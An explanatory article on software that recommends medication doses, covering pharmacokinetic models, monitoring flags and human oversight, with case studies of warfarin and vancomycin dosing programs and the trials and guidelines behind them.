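# Human oversight and monitoring requirements for AI that recommends medication doses

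## Why a recommended dose comes with a measurement

Software that recommends drug doses dates back more than fifty years. Le, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Informed Precision Dosing*, trace one branch of it to the cardiologist Roger Jelliffe and the pharmacologist Lewis Sheiner, who published a paper in 1969 on computer-aided treatment with anticoagulants (drugs that slow blood clotting). Hospitals now also use such programs for antibiotics and insulin, and some patients use them at home. People differ in how fast they eliminate a drug and how strongly they respond to it, so a standard dose is too much for some patients and too little for others.

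A dosing agent is software that turns a patient's data into a recommended dose or dose change, whatever method it uses. The recommendation usually comes with a condition, called a monitoring flag, which can be a measurement to take, a value out of range, or a reason to doubt the recommendation. For example, the clinician may have to order a blood test in two days, hold the dose if a result exceeds a limit, or recheck the recommendation because the record lacks a current weight.

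### Four ways to compute a dose

The simplest dosing agents apply a dosing protocol, a fixed set of rules that clinicians write in advance to match each measurement to a dose change. A rule might cut the weekly dose by a tenth when a test result is slightly high, and anyone can check the new dose on paper. Protocols suit titration, in which a clinician uses measurements to adjust a dose step by step towards a target.

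A pharmacokinetic model describes what the body does to a drug, using equations that researchers fit to drug levels from earlier patients. As Le and colleagues explain, the model includes a typical patient's curve of drug concentration over time, adjustments for characteristics such as weight and kidney function, and an estimate of how much individuals differ from that curve. This estimate is important for monitoring because it gives the model's likely error before anyone takes a blood sample.

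To produce a learned policy, a developer supplies records of past treatment, and an algorithm works out which dose to recommend for each patient state. Many such policies use reinforcement learning, which *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as treating dosing as a series of decisions that the software revises as the patient's condition changes. The policy need not contain any equation for the drug, so a clinician who doubts a recommendation has less to check it against.

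The newest design pairs a language model with a calculator. The language model reads the notes or talks with the patient, picks out the values, passes them to a formula or a pharmacokinetic program, and puts the answer into words. The arithmetic is done outside the language model because doses that come directly from a chatbot can be unreliable. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of six chatbots, almost always in their free versions, on three cases of kidney failure between July and September 2025. The investigators compared the chatbots' antibiotic doses with a consensus they had drawn from the literature. Mean agreement was 63%, ranging from 28% for Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a chatbot trained on medical literature. When one investigator gave the same chatbot the same case three times, the highest daily dose was up to eleven times the lowest.

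One answer in that series shows how a reader could miss such an error. Claude correctly scaled the flow of a dialysis machine to a 10 kg child, then recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day, which it converted to 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour. The correct conversion is 1.3 to 1.7, and the daily dose was less than half of what the literature supports. The answers came from free models of mid-2025, which have since been superseded, and the cases were hard enough that experts also give ranges. Of the answers, 98% advised measuring the drug level, but only 37% acknowledged any uncertainty about the dose. The advice to measure was sound, but the result comes back only after the patient has had the first dose.

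### Clearance, exposure and the therapeutic range

Clearance is the volume of blood the body frees of a drug per unit of time. A clearance of 4 litres per hour means that the liver and kidneys, which do most of this work, remove each hour the amount of drug that 4 litres of blood contain. Clearance sets exposure, and the usual measure of total exposure is the AUC, the area under the curve of drug concentration over time. Benet and Sodhi (2025), in *Simplifying Pharmacokinetics, Applying it to Drug and Dosage Form Development*, give the relation on which most dosing rests: the AUC equals the dose that reaches the bloodstream divided by clearance. For a drug given repeatedly into a vein, this becomes

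average AUC = dose rate / clearance.

Doubling the dose rate doubles the AUC, and so does halving the clearance. The prescription specifies the dose rate, but a clinician has to estimate the clearance from factors that correlate with it or calculate it from a measured drug level. For a few drugs, the AUC does not always rise in proportion to the dose rate. StatPearls, a medical reference work, lists the epilepsy drug phenytoin among those whose elimination can saturate. Once the body is removing the drug as fast as it can, a small increase in dose can cause a large rise in concentration.

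How much error a patient can bear depends on the therapeutic range, the span of drug level or effect in which benefit is likely and harm acceptable. Quest Diagnostics' *Drug Half-Life, Steady State, and Recommended Sample Collection Time* adds the words "for most patients", and the qualification is a real one. Jenkins, Casazza and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Drug Therapy*, point out that these ranges come from populations and may not be the best window for a given person. (Most of them work for a company with a dosing-related platform of its own, though the point is a standard one.)

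A drug has a narrow therapeutic index when its effective and harmful doses lie close together. US regulations, as quoted by Liu and colleagues, define this as a lowest toxic blood concentration less than twice the lowest effective one, or a median lethal dose less than twice the median effective dose. In practice, regulators judge each drug individually and their lists differ between countries, but warfarin, digoxin, lithium, phenytoin and the transplant drug tacrolimus appear on many of them. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Setting and Implementing Standards for Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* lists five features of these drugs: therapeutic and toxic doses are close together; a level that is too high or too low can cause serious harm; clinicians monitor treatment with laboratory measures; they often change doses in very small amounts; and exposure varies little when the same person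 takes the same drug again.

Measuring works because exposure to these drugs varies more between people than within one person from week to week. If it varied widely within each patient, one week's level would be a poor guide to the next. Because it doesn't, a single well-timed test can show whether a patient's exposure is above or below average.

### A model that is right on average

An invented drug shows how large those differences can be. Its target AUC is 500 mg·h/L over 24 hours, with an acceptable range of 400 to 600. The dosing agent uses a good pharmacokinetic model, which predicts a clearance of 4 L/h from the patient's age, weight and kidney function. The prediction is unbiased, meaning that half of patients with these characteristics clear the drug faster than 4 L/h and half more slowly. The agent therefore recommends 500 × 4 = 2,000 mg a day.

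Patients of the same age, weight and kidney function still clear a drug at different rates. Suppose the natural logarithm of their clearance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.35. About two-thirds of patients then have a clearance between 2.8 and 5.7 L/h.

1. At 2,000 mg a day, the AUC is 600 when clearance is 2,000 / 600 = 3.33 L/h, and 400 when clearance is 2,000 / 400 = 5.00 L/h. A patient lands in range only with a clearance between those two values.
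2. On the log scale, 3.33 lies ln(3.33 / 4) = −0.182 from the middle and 5.00 lies ln(5 / 4) = +0.223 from it. Divided by 0.35, these distances are −0.52 and +0.64 standard deviations.
3. A bell curve has 30% of its area below −0.52 and 74% below +0.64. The difference is 44%.

So even with a model that is right on average, 44% of patients land in range, 30% get too much and 26% get too little. A different starting dose does not help, because the best target for this range, an AUC of about 490, also puts 44% of patients inside it. For 90% of patients to land in range on the first dose, the standard deviation would have to fall from 0.35 to about 0.12, which would require far better information about each patient than age, weight and a kidney test.

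The figure of 0.35 is invented, but it is an ordinary value, equivalent to a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a share of the mean) of about 36%. *A Systematic Review of Pharmacokinetic Models of Vancomycin in Adult Patients (2020-2024)* (Fresquet-Molina, Allende-Bandres and colleagues, 2025) covers 24 models of vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections, and reports between-patient variation in clearance from 7% to 67.7%. With 7% variation, the calculation above would put nearly every patient in range, compared with about a quarter at 67.7%.

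Patient characteristics explain only part of the variation in clearance. In *Population pharmacokinetic modeling and clinical application of vancomycin in Chinese patients*, an intensive care study, accounting for them reduced the variation from 53% to 42%. *Serum Creatinine and Serum Cystatin C are Both Relevant Renal Markers* reports that adding creatinine, a waste product whose blood level rises as the kidneys fail, reduced it from 47% to 34% in newborns.

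Hospital results are similar to the invented ones. Of 36 critically ill patients in *Vancomycin levels for Bayesian dose-optimization in critical care*, 14 had a therapeutic exposure, 17 were below it and 5 were above. Levels are often out of range even after a first measurement. *Systematic Comparison of Hospital-Wide Standard and Model-Based Therapeutic Drug Monitoring of Vancomycin* looked at pairs of consecutive levels under standard monitoring and found only 48.1% of the second levels in range. The largest of these studies, *Improved Vancomycin Target Attainment Following a Quasi-Experimental Change in Pharmacokinetic Model*, covers about 51,000 patients and is by a software vendor's own staff. Hughes, Tong and Hughes (2025) report that changing the default model in 16 health systems raised the share of patients with an AUC of 400 to 600 from 46.5% to 51.1%, which left about half still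 outside the range.

### When the sample is too early

A measured drug level can mislead, usually because of when the sample was taken. Half-life is the time it takes for the concentration of a drug to fall by half. StatPearls gives it as 0.693 × volume of distribution / clearance, where the volume of distribution is the volume the drug would fill if its concentration were the same everywhere as in the blood. With repeated doses, the drug builds up until the body removes as much per day as the patient receives, a balance called steady state. Reaching it takes about five half-lives, and the formula for average AUC holds only from then on.

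Suppose the invented drug has a volume of distribution of 60 litres and is given as a continuous drip of 2,000 mg a day, without a larger first dose. The acceptable AUC of 400 to 600 then corresponds to a steady level of 16.7 to 25 mg/L. Two patients give blood after 24 hours.

| | Typical patient | Slow-clearing patient |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 4 L/h | 2 L/h |
| Half-life | 10.4 hours | 20.8 hours |
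| Level at 24 hours | 16.6 mg/L | 22.9 mg/L |
| Level at steady state | 20.8 mg/L | 41.7 mg/L |
| AUC over 24 hours at steady state | 500 | 1,000 |

Someone who compares the 24-hour levels with the range will misjudge both patients. The typical patient looks slightly underdosed and may receive an increase, although the dose is exactly right. The slow-clearing patient looks fine, but less than four hours later that patient's level passes 25 mg/L and keeps rising to twice the target. About one patient in forty would clear the drug this slowly or more slowly.

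In the first hours, the drug level depends mostly on the volume the drug spreads into, and clearance shows its effect only later. Low clearance also lengthens the half-life, so the effect takes longest to appear in the patients at greatest risk. Unbound Medicine's *PHARMACOKINETIC PARAMETERS* calls levels from before steady state "potentially misleading" and recommends doing most monitoring at steady state. It notes that a level is 87.5% of the way there after three half-lives and 93.75% after four. But waiting is risky for a patient with a dangerous infection. Le and colleagues explain that software with a pharmacokinetic model can use an early sample, because it compares the measured level with the one expected at that hour and updates the dose from the difference. The software needs the true times of the doses and the blood draw.

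### Other reasons to measure

Hospital patients do not stay the same for long, nor do their records stay correct, although everything so far assumes that they do. Jenkins and colleagues note that clearance can change within hours to days in sepsis, kidney injury or critical illness, so a dose that suited the patient on Monday may be far off by Wednesday. Le and colleagues give the example of premature infants, whose kidneys mature rapidly in the first four weeks of life.

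Inputs can also be wrong for ordinary reasons, as when staff mistype a weight or the software picks up an old laboratory value. In one case that Hambrick and colleagues wrote for their chatbots, a woman has passed no urine for 24 hours, and her creatinine has risen from 1.5 to 3.0 mg/dL since yesterday. A formula that treats kidney function as inversely proportional to creatinine would estimate twice as much function from yesterday's value as from today's. Even today's value would lead to an overestimate, because creatinine takes time to accumulate and her kidneys have almost stopped working. A drug level would reveal the error whichever value the software had used.

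Harm can also go unnoticed until a test shows it. A patient whose blood clots far too slowly may feel well until the first bleed, but the INR (international normalised ratio), a blood test of clotting time used to dose warfarin, shows the danger earlier. Early kidney damage from a drug is also painless. If the kidneys clear that drug, the damage slows its removal, so its level rises on an unchanged dose and can injure the kidneys further.

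The INR measures a drug's effect, whereas a vancomycin level measures the amount of drug in the blood. The effect is usually the better guide when there is a quick, reliable test for it. Jenkins and colleagues stress that a drug's concentration in blood is an imperfect stand-in for what happens at the site of an infection or inside a tumour. They add that for many drugs, the ability to measure levels has outpaced the evidence that acting on them helps patients. A flag that calls for a test therefore also needs a reason, namely that the result would change the dose in time to matter.

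### Five kinds of flag

The reasons to measure, together with the limits of the models, give five kinds of monitoring flag.

| Flag | What triggers it | Example with the invented drug |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement due | A set time has passed since the start, the last test or a dose change | No level yet, 24 hours into treatment |
| Result out of range | A level, an effect or a safety test crosses a limit | Estimated AUC of 640 |
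| Input missing or stale | The calculation lacks a value or uses an old one | Creatinine is three days old |
| Poor model fit or high uncertainty | The measured level is far from the predicted one, or the range of likely exposures is wide | Level of 35 mg/L where the model predicted 16.6 |
| Patient outside the validated population | Nobody has tested the model in patients like this one | A child, with a model built on adults |

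A result out of range is the easiest flag to understand and the only one of the five that indicates a problem already present in the patient's body. The others concern what the clinician or the software lacks. The threshold for poor fit is the hardest to set. In *Subgroup-based model selection to improve the prediction of vancomycin concentrations*, models for intensive care had average errors of 23% to 30% when predicting later levels. A flag raised at every error above 20% would appear constantly, and staff would soon stop reading it. A threshold of 100% would miss patients whose dose needs attention. Possible causes of a large error include an unusual patient, a dose that nobody gave and a blood sample with the wrong time on it, so the right response is to check the record before changing the dose.

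A patient can fall outside the validated population without any number looking odd. Le and colleagues give the example of a model built on newborns, which does not fit an older child. Less obviously, people with a body mass index of 40 or more are underrepresented in the studies that validate vancomycin software, as Ekkelboom, Hobart and colleagues (2025) note in *Impact of Sampling Strategy and Population Model on Bayesian Estimates of Vancomycin*. The software still computes a dose for these patients. Hospitals also differ, and *Safety Monitoring of High-Risk Antibiotics Using Artificial Intelligence* concludes from the uneven performance of these models that each hospital should validate its software locally.

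### Who can stop the dose

A blocking flag stops the dose until someone resolves it, while an advisory flag warns the clinician without stopping the dose. An override is a clinician's decision to proceed despite a flag or to reject a recommendation.

The choice between blocking and advisory should depend on which error would do more harm, a wrong dose or a late one. When a creatinine result is missing, the answer differs between the first dose and later ones. The size of a loading dose, a large first dose that raises the drug level quickly, depends on the volume of distribution and hardly at all on clearance; StatPearls says that it generally needs no change when the kidneys or liver work poorly. There is therefore little reason to hold the first dose of an urgent antibiotic until the kidney test comes back. Maintenance doses depend directly on clearance, so a missing result is a fair reason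 to block them.

Flags also need someone to receive them, and here arrangements differ in how much the software does without asking.

With a human in the loop, a person approves each dose before it takes effect. A pharmacist, for example, checks the recommendation of 2,000 mg a day and signs it. Le and colleagues call this "provider in the loop", where the clinician makes the final decision based on the whole patient. But people can approve a dose without properly checking it because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. They may follow a wrong suggestion or miss a problem the system didn't flag.

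With a human on the loop, the system acts within set limits while a person supervises and can intervene. The software might change the drip rate by up to 10% on its own and call a nurse for any larger change. How safe this is depends on the limits and on whether the supervisor has the time and information to step in.

A closed loop measures the patient and changes the dose itself, without approval of each change. A person may still be on the loop, watching it run. The design suits drugs whose effect a sensor can read every few minutes, but not drugs whose level takes a laboratory half a day to measure. Blocking flags work differently here because there may be nobody at hand to resolve them. The designers have to decide beforehand whether the pump stops, falls back to a fixed rate or sounds an alarm when the sensor fails or a reading makes no sense. Stopping is not always safe, because too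 little of a drug can harm a patient as well as too much.

Under United States law, a medical device is a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Unlike a drug, it does not work mainly through chemical action in the body. Software can be a medical device. FDA grants 510(k) clearance, which is permission to market a device, when the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This is unrelated to the body's clearance of a drug.

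## Warfarin: software that doses from a clotting test

Warfarin is an anticoagulant for people with an irregular heartbeat (atrial fibrillation), a mechanical heart valve or an earlier clot in a leg or lung. Many patients now take newer drugs that need no routine clotting test. But warfarin is still the standard after mechanical valve replacement, and in poorer countries it is often the only viable option, as Marcolino, Rezende and colleagues (2026) note in *Development, Implementation, and Assessment of a Computer Decision Support System*.

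A clinician enters today's INR, and the program combines it with earlier INRs, the current dose and the target INR. It then returns a dose and the date of the next test. Medical Algorithms' *dosing algorithm of ryan et al coventry or warwickhire method* describes one published rule, which starts by dividing today's INR by the target. The dose stays the same if the result is between 0.80 and 1.20, which means an INR from 2.0 to 3.0 for the common target of 2.5. Outside those limits, the program adjusts the dose. Other programs use Bayesian updating to estimate each patient's response from past results.

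The INR is itself a calculation:

INR = (patient's clotting time / normal clotting time)^ISI

The ISI, or international sensitivity index, corrects for differences between the chemicals that laboratories use to start clotting. If blood takes 24 seconds to clot and the normal time is 12, the INR is 2.0 with an ISI of 1.0 and 2.3 with an ISI of 1.2. A laboratory that uses the wrong ISI therefore sends the software a wrong INR, and the dosing rule cannot detect the error.

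### Why the test date belongs to the dose

Warfarin stops the body from recycling vitamin K, which the liver needs to make four clotting factors (proteins that make blood clot). It does not affect the factors already in the bloodstream, which take time to run down. Factor VII has a half-life of about 6 hours, but prothrombin, whose decline matters more for preventing clots, has a half-life of roughly 60 hours. In the first days of treatment, the INR can therefore reach its target before the patient has much protection.

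Later dose changes are also slow to show. Warfarin has a half-life of around 40 hours, so its level in the body takes about eight days to settle after a change in the daily dose. A clinician who raises the dose again after a test on day two will probably see the INR overshoot the following week.

Waiting too long is also risky because the right dose changes. Leafy vegetables contain vitamin K and lower the INR. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, slows the breakdown of warfarin and raises the INR. The Brazilian program that Marcolino and colleagues built has fields for vitamin K in the diet, tea, missed doses, other medicines and hospital stays. Staff type in this information, so the program cannot account for a new drug that nobody mentions.

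### One patient, three visits

Suppose a 70-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation takes 35 mg of warfarin a week and has a target INR of 2.5. The ratios below follow the published rule, but the dose changes and intervals are illustrative.

| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0 | 28 | 35 |
| INR | 2.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| INR / target | 1.08 | 1.92 | 1.08 |
| Weekly dose | Stays at 35 mg | Omit one day's dose, then 28 mg | Stays at 28 mg |
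| Next test | In six weeks | In one week | In one week |

Two weeks after the first visit, a cardiologist prescribes amiodarone and tells the clinic, which moves the next test from day 42 to day 28. The patient has no bleeding at the second visit, so the clinic omits a dose and cuts the rest by a fifth. Without the cardiologist's message, she would have taken the full dose for another two weeks.

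Her INR is 2.7 at both the first and third visits, and both times the dose stays the same. Only the date of the next test differs. At the third visit, the new dose has not yet had its full effect and amiodarone will keep accumulating for weeks, so her INR may not stay at 2.7.

Trials of dosing software usually measure time in therapeutic range, the share of days on which the INR is within its target range. The usual method draws a straight line between consecutive tests. For this patient, the line from 2.7 to 4.8 crosses 3.0 on day 4, and the line back down crosses it on day 34. That gives 5 days in range out of 35, or 14%. But she took no amiodarone until day 14, and her INR had probably stayed near 2.7 until then, so she was more likely in range for 15 days or more. The measure depends partly on when patients test, and the software changes that timing.

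### What guidelines say about a raised INR

The American College of Chest Physicians published guidance on managing warfarin in 2012, and the American Society of Hematology did so in 2018. Their advice is similar:

| Situation | Advice |
|---|---|
| One INR up to 0.5 outside the range in a previously stable patient | Keep the dose and test again within one to two weeks (Chest Physicians) |
| INR 4.5 to 10, no bleeding | Do not give vitamin K routinely (both); pause warfarin (Hematology) |
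| INR above 10, no bleeding | Give vitamin K by mouth (Chest Physicians) |
| Life-threatening bleeding | Stop warfarin, give vitamin K into a vein and replace clotting factors, preferably with a concentrate (both) |

When the INR is further above range but still below 4.5, clinics commonly lower the dose or omit one and test sooner. Vitamin K lowers the INR faster, but a small dose did not reduce bleeding in a randomised trial of patients with an INR of 4.5 to 10.

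The British Committee for Standards in Haematology set different limits in its 2011 guidance. For a patient who isn't bleeding, clinicians omit one or two doses and lower the maintenance dose if the INR is above 5, and give vitamin K by mouth if it is above 8. A patient with an INR of 9 and no bleeding would receive vitamin K under the British guidance but not routinely under the American. Whoever installs dosing software has to check which guidance its limits come from. The software also needs input on whether the patient is bleeding, because an INR of 3.5 in someone with a bleed in the brain is an emergency.

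For stable patients, the Chest Physicians guideline suggests INR tests up to 12 weeks apart, where stable means at least three months of consistent results without a dose change. The Hematology guideline suggests testing these patients every 6 to 12 weeks, but at intervals of no more than 4 weeks after a dose change for an out-of-range INR. These recommendations are weak, and starting an interacting drug is a reason to test earlier.

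### The 2008 trial

*An international multicenter randomized study of computer-assisted oral anticoagulant dosage* (Poller, Keown and colleagues, 2008), the largest test of warfarin software, randomised 13,219 patients at 32 centres in 13 countries. Experienced medical staff chose the dose for 6,503 patients, and one of two commercial programs, PARMA 5 or DAWN AC, assisted with the dose for the other 6,716. The analysis covered 13,052 patients, 18,617 patient-years and almost 390,000 INR tests.

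Time in range was 65.9% with the software and 64.7% with staff alone, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *Computer-assisted dosage as good as manual, says study*. The difference is statistically significant but small, about four days a year. HemOnc Today's *Computer programs reliable when assigning anticoagulants* (2008) reports 513 bleeding and clotting events with the software and 555 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

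The result was more striking in the 3,209 patients treated for a clot in a leg or lung, who had 6.1 events per 100 patient-years with the software and 9.1 without, as PharmaTimes reported in *Computer dosing vindicated in anticoagulant trial*. This result calls for caution because patients with atrial fibrillation or mechanical valves showed no such benefit, and a gain of 1.2 percentage points in time in range seems too small to prevent a third of events. In the DAWN AC part of the trial, with 2,631 patients, time in range rose from 63.4% to 66.8%, yet events were almost identical in the two groups, according to *A multicentre randomised assessment of the DAWN AC computer-assisted oral anticoagulant dosage* (2017).

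The safest reading is that the software did as well as specialists and that choosing a dose was faster with it. CORDIS's *European action on anticoagulation (eaa)*, the European Commission's record of the project, gives an average time of 94 seconds to choose a dose with the software and 149 seconds without it.

Clinics with less expertise may have more to gain. Marcolino and colleagues found that warfarin patients in primary care in Divinópolis, Brazil, averaged only 44% of their time in range. But the evidence from general practice is not encouraging. *Computerized advice on drug dosage to improve prescribing practice* (Gillaizeau, Chan and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in which time close to the target INR rose by 8 percentage points in practices that received education and by 11 in practices that also received DAWN AC advice. The trial found no evidence of a real difference between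 the approaches.

Gillaizeau and colleagues could pool six comparisons, in which software added 3.7 percentage points to time in range. It also reduced clotting events by about a third, but the reduction in bleeding was not significant. They rated the studies as generally low in quality and suggested that better timing of blood tests may explain the improved control. If so, a clinic that follows the software's doses but not its test dates could lose much of the benefit.

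### When staff step in

Warfarin dosing software is normally used with human oversight, but the published trials contain little information about how often the person overseeing it changed the dose. Gillaizeau and colleagues judged it unclear whether the programs in the 2008 trial advised prescribers directly. The trial's results therefore apply to software used by experienced staff and cannot show how it would perform unattended.

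In an earlier trial by Poller's group in 1998, staff intervened at first but after a few weeks used only the computer's doses, according to Relias Media's *Computers beat out staff*. Patients in the computer group spent 63% of days in range, compared with 53% under traditional dosing, so the trust was justified on average. But an observer cannot tell justified trust from automation bias, and the average doesn't show whether staff would still have caught a bad dose.

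Some programs give no recommendation in difficult cases, which works as a blocking flag. DAWN AC gave none on 5.7% of occasions in its part of the 2008 trial. By 2005, TRODIS, a program that Dutch clinics had used in various forms since the 1970s, proposed a dose in only about 60% of cases, and physicians overruled a quarter of those proposals. Physicians therefore set or changed the dose in about 55% of cases, which takes more work but keeps them practiced at dosing.

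Changing the dose less often is not always better. In a small 1998 trial that Gillaizeau and colleagues include, clinicians changed the dose on 47% of occasions and the software on 31%. But INRs below 2, which raise the risk of clots, were about one and a half times as common in the software group.

### Faults in the software and in the test

Marcolino and colleagues had health professionals use a prototype without dosing advice for eight months, in 4,022 consultations with 514 patients. Of the ten who then completed a questionnaire, eight reported occasional freezing or failures and two reported frequent problems. The developers worked on stability and added 210 recommendations, which clinicians can accept or override. A team then entered invented patients and checked that the advice matched the intended rules. This method can find coding errors in the rules, but not rules that are clinically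 wrong or situations that nobody thought to invent. The study measured usability and has no results on bleeding, clots or INR control after the advice went live.

Staff can correct an entry in the program only on the day they make it. This safety feature prevents anyone from altering old records, but it also means that a mistyped INR noticed the next morning stays in the patient's history.

Software that works correctly can also recommend the wrong dose if the test result is wrong. In November 2018, the FDA announced a recall of more than 1.1 million packages of CoaguChek XS strips, which patients and clinics use to measure the INR from a finger prick. The strips could give higher readings than a laboratory test. A program given such a reading would lower the dose of a patient who needed the full amount. The reports to the FDA included two strokes. Comparing readings with laboratory results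 exposes this kind of error, and the European project behind the 2008 trial found that quality-control exercises brought local INRs closer to reference values.

### Genes and machine learning

Much of the difference in dose between patients is genetic. Variants of the gene CYP2C9 affect how fast the liver breaks down warfarin, and variants of VKORC1 affect how sensitive the body is to it. In 2009 the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium, which pooled data from several continents, published a formula that estimates the dose from these genes, age, body size and other medicines. The formula was most useful for people who need unusually low or high doses.

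Trials of such formulas gave mixed results. COAG, a US trial of 1,015 patients published in 2013, compared a formula that included genes with one that did not, and both groups spent about 45% of the first four weeks in range. In the European EU-PACT trial of the same year, patients dosed with a genetic formula spent 67% of twelve weeks in range, compared with 60% for those given standard starting doses. The results may differ partly because EU-PACT compared its formula with standard doses rather than with another formula. GIFT (2017) followed about 1,600 older patients after hip or knee surgery. With genetic dosing, 10.8% died or had a major bleed, a clot or an INR of 4 or more, compared with 14.7% without it, and fewer high INRs accounted for much of the difference. Genetic information helps mainly with the first doses, because later INR results reflect the patient's actual response, which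 already includes the effect of the genes.

Machine learning has mostly been applied to the same problem, predicting a dose. In *Can artificial intelligence improve precision dosing?*, Alaqab, Alfaqeeh and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to December 2025 and found eight warfarin studies. They tabulate prediction error for these studies, but not bleeding or clots. In the only study from 2025, which used the records of 413 patients in China, the model predicted 94% of doses to within 20% of the actual dose. In the largest, from 2021, which covered 10,362 patients, the figure was 34%. The populations and methods differ too much for a fair comparison, but a high score in a few hundred patients is weak evidence that a model will work elsewhere.

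These scores also depend on doses that clinicians had already found by repeated testing, so reproducing those doses well doesn't show that a model would make a new patient safer. One of the eight studies predicted the INR itself, with an average error of 0.50. Its target range was 1.5 to 2.5, so a patient predicted to be in the middle could easily be at the edge, and a blood test would be needed to find out.

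## Vancomycin: software that updates the dose from a blood level

Hospitals give vancomycin into a vein, mostly for infections with MRSA (methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*), a bacterium that penicillins and most related antibiotics cannot kill. Too low a dose lets the infection continue, and too high a dose can injure the kidneys. No quick test like the INR measures these effects, because an infection can take days to respond and creatinine rises only after kidney injury has begun. Dosing software therefore adjusts the dose using the drug's level in the blood.

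The software usually relies on model-informed precision dosing, which combines a pharmacokinetic model's prediction with the patient's own blood levels.

### From one blood level to a new dose

The invented drug used earlier can illustrate the steps.

1. The pharmacist chooses a population model, which researchers have fitted to patients similar to this one.
2. The software reads the patient's covariates, the characteristics that the model uses, such as age, weight and creatinine. It predicts a clearance of 4 L/h, with a standard deviation of 0.35 on the log scale.
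3. For an AUC of 500, the first dose is 2,000 mg a day by continuous drip. As calculated earlier, this puts 44% of such patients in range.
4. A nurse draws blood at steady state and the laboratory reports 29.8 mg/L. The drip delivers 83.3 mg an hour, so the level implies a clearance of 83.3 / 29.8 = 2.8 L/h.
5. The software combines the predicted and the measured clearance in a Bayesian update.
6. It multiplies the combined estimate by the target AUC to get the new dose.

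The update depends on how far the measurement can be trusted. Assays are not exact, recorded times are often slightly off, and no patient follows the model's curve perfectly. Suppose that these errors together have a standard deviation of 0.20 on the log scale. The prediction and the measurement each count in proportion to their precision, which is 1 / (standard deviation)²:

precision of the prediction = 1 / 0.35² = 8.2

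precision of the measurement = 1 / 0.20² = 25

new standard deviation = 1 / √(8.2 + 25) = 0.17

The measurement has about 75% of the total precision, so it gets 75% of the weight:

ln(new clearance) = 0.25 × ln(4) + 0.75 × ln(2.8)

This gives a clearance of 3.06 L/h and a new dose of about 1,530 mg a day. A clinician who treated the measured level as exact would give 1,400 mg.

The limits of the acceptable range are still −0.182 and +0.223 from the middle on the log scale, but they are now 1.05 standard deviations below it and 1.28 above it. About 75% of patients land between them, compared with 44% before the blood test. About 15% of patients get too much and 10% too little. A second level would raise the share in range to about 87% if its error is independent of the first and the patient's clearance has not changed. If someone recorded the wrong drip rate, both levels would contain the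 same mistake and the software would underestimate the uncertainty in its estimate.

The formula for the new standard deviation does not include the measured level, so a result of 29.8 mg/L and an implausible 298 mg/L would both give 0.17. The software therefore needs a separate check on how well the level fits the prediction.

Real programs estimate clearance and volume of distribution together by searching for the most probable combination. *Model-informed AUC-guided dosing for parenteral vancomycin in critically ill patients* (Gundlach, Kunkel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the University Hospital of Würzburg in Germany used such a program. A clinical pharmacist ran InsightRX Nova, a commercial program, and phoned or wrote to the physician with a recommendation. When no pharmacist was on duty, such as at weekends, staff measured a blood level just before the next dose so that the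 physician could judge the exposure without the software.

### Why the target is an AUC

Rybak, Le and colleagues (2020) wrote the current US consensus guideline for four professional societies. For serious MRSA infections, they recommend a ratio of AUC to MIC of 400 to 600. The MIC, or minimum inhibitory concentration, is the lowest drug concentration that stops the bacterium from growing in the laboratory. It is 1 mg/L or less for more than 90% of MRSA samples, and laboratory methods cannot reliably distinguish 1 from 0.5 or 2. They therefore advise clinicians to assume an MIC of 1 in most cases, so the target is an AUC of 400 to 600 mg·h/L over 24 hours.

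An earlier guideline, from 2009, also set a target ratio of at least 400, but because the AUC was hard to calculate on a ward, it recommended a trough (the drug level just before the next dose) of 15 to 20 mg/L as a substitute. Patients with the same trough can have very different AUCs. Suppose three patients receive the invented drug as a quick injection every 12 hours, and clinicians adjust each patient's dose until the trough is 15 mg/L.

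| Clearance | Dose every 12 hours | Trough | AUC over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 L/h | 443 mg | 15 mg/L | 443 |
| 4 L/h | 1,103 mg | 15 mg/L | 551 |
| 6 L/h | 2,088 mg | 15 mg/L | 696 |

A patient who clears the drug quickly needs a much higher peak to have 15 mg/L left after 12 hours. With a trough of 20 mg/L, which the 2009 guideline also accepted, the AUCs would be 590, 735 and 928. Aiming for a high trough therefore protected patients from underdosing but not overdosing. Rybak and colleagues no longer recommend monitoring by trough alone for serious MRSA infections, and they note that the benefit of higher troughs was never well documented.

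The upper limit of 600 comes from studies of acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function. In one study of 323 patients cited in the guideline, an AUC of 677 or more on the first day was associated with three to four times the risk. Kidney injury itself raises the AUC, which can explain part of such an association. But this is less likely to explain first-day values, since most injuries appear between days 4 and 17.

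The lower limit has weaker support. Many of the studies behind it calculated clearance from kidney function alone, which Rybak and colleagues say usually overestimates vancomycin clearance by 40% to 50%. If so, a calculated AUC of 400 was really 560 to 600. Two later studies that used Bayesian estimates found better results at higher exposures. In one, the thresholds were 521 on the first day and 650 on the second. A prospective study of 265 patients with MRSA in the blood found no significant difference in treatment failure between those above and below 650. Patients at or below 515 did best when the investigators counted both treatment failure and kidney injury. Only 54 patients were at or below 400, too few to show whether a lower exposure would be enough.

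### Disputes since 2020

In 2022, Japan followed the US guideline in moving from troughs to the AUC, but *Is it time to recommend AUC-based vancomycin therapeutic drug monitoring only?*, a 2024 survey in China, still describes the best practice as controversial. Some American hospitals still use troughs. Montefiore Medical Center's *Vancomycin Dosing Guidance* (2026) sets a target trough of 10 to 15 mg/L, lower than the 2009 target, and calls for measuring the level before the fourth dose.

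Specialists also disagree about how many levels the software needs. Two are preferable under the guideline, the first taken one or two hours after an infusion and the second at the end of the dosing interval. The guideline cites a randomised trial of 65 patients in which using both may have improved cure rates. Le, who helped write the guideline, and colleagues now describe one level as adequate. Hall, Brown and colleagues studied single early levels because few data supported them (*Model-Informed Precision Dosing Improves Outcomes in Patients Receiving Vancomycin for Gram-Positive Infections*, 2024). A single level is easier to collect, but if it looks wrong, there is no second level to compare it with.

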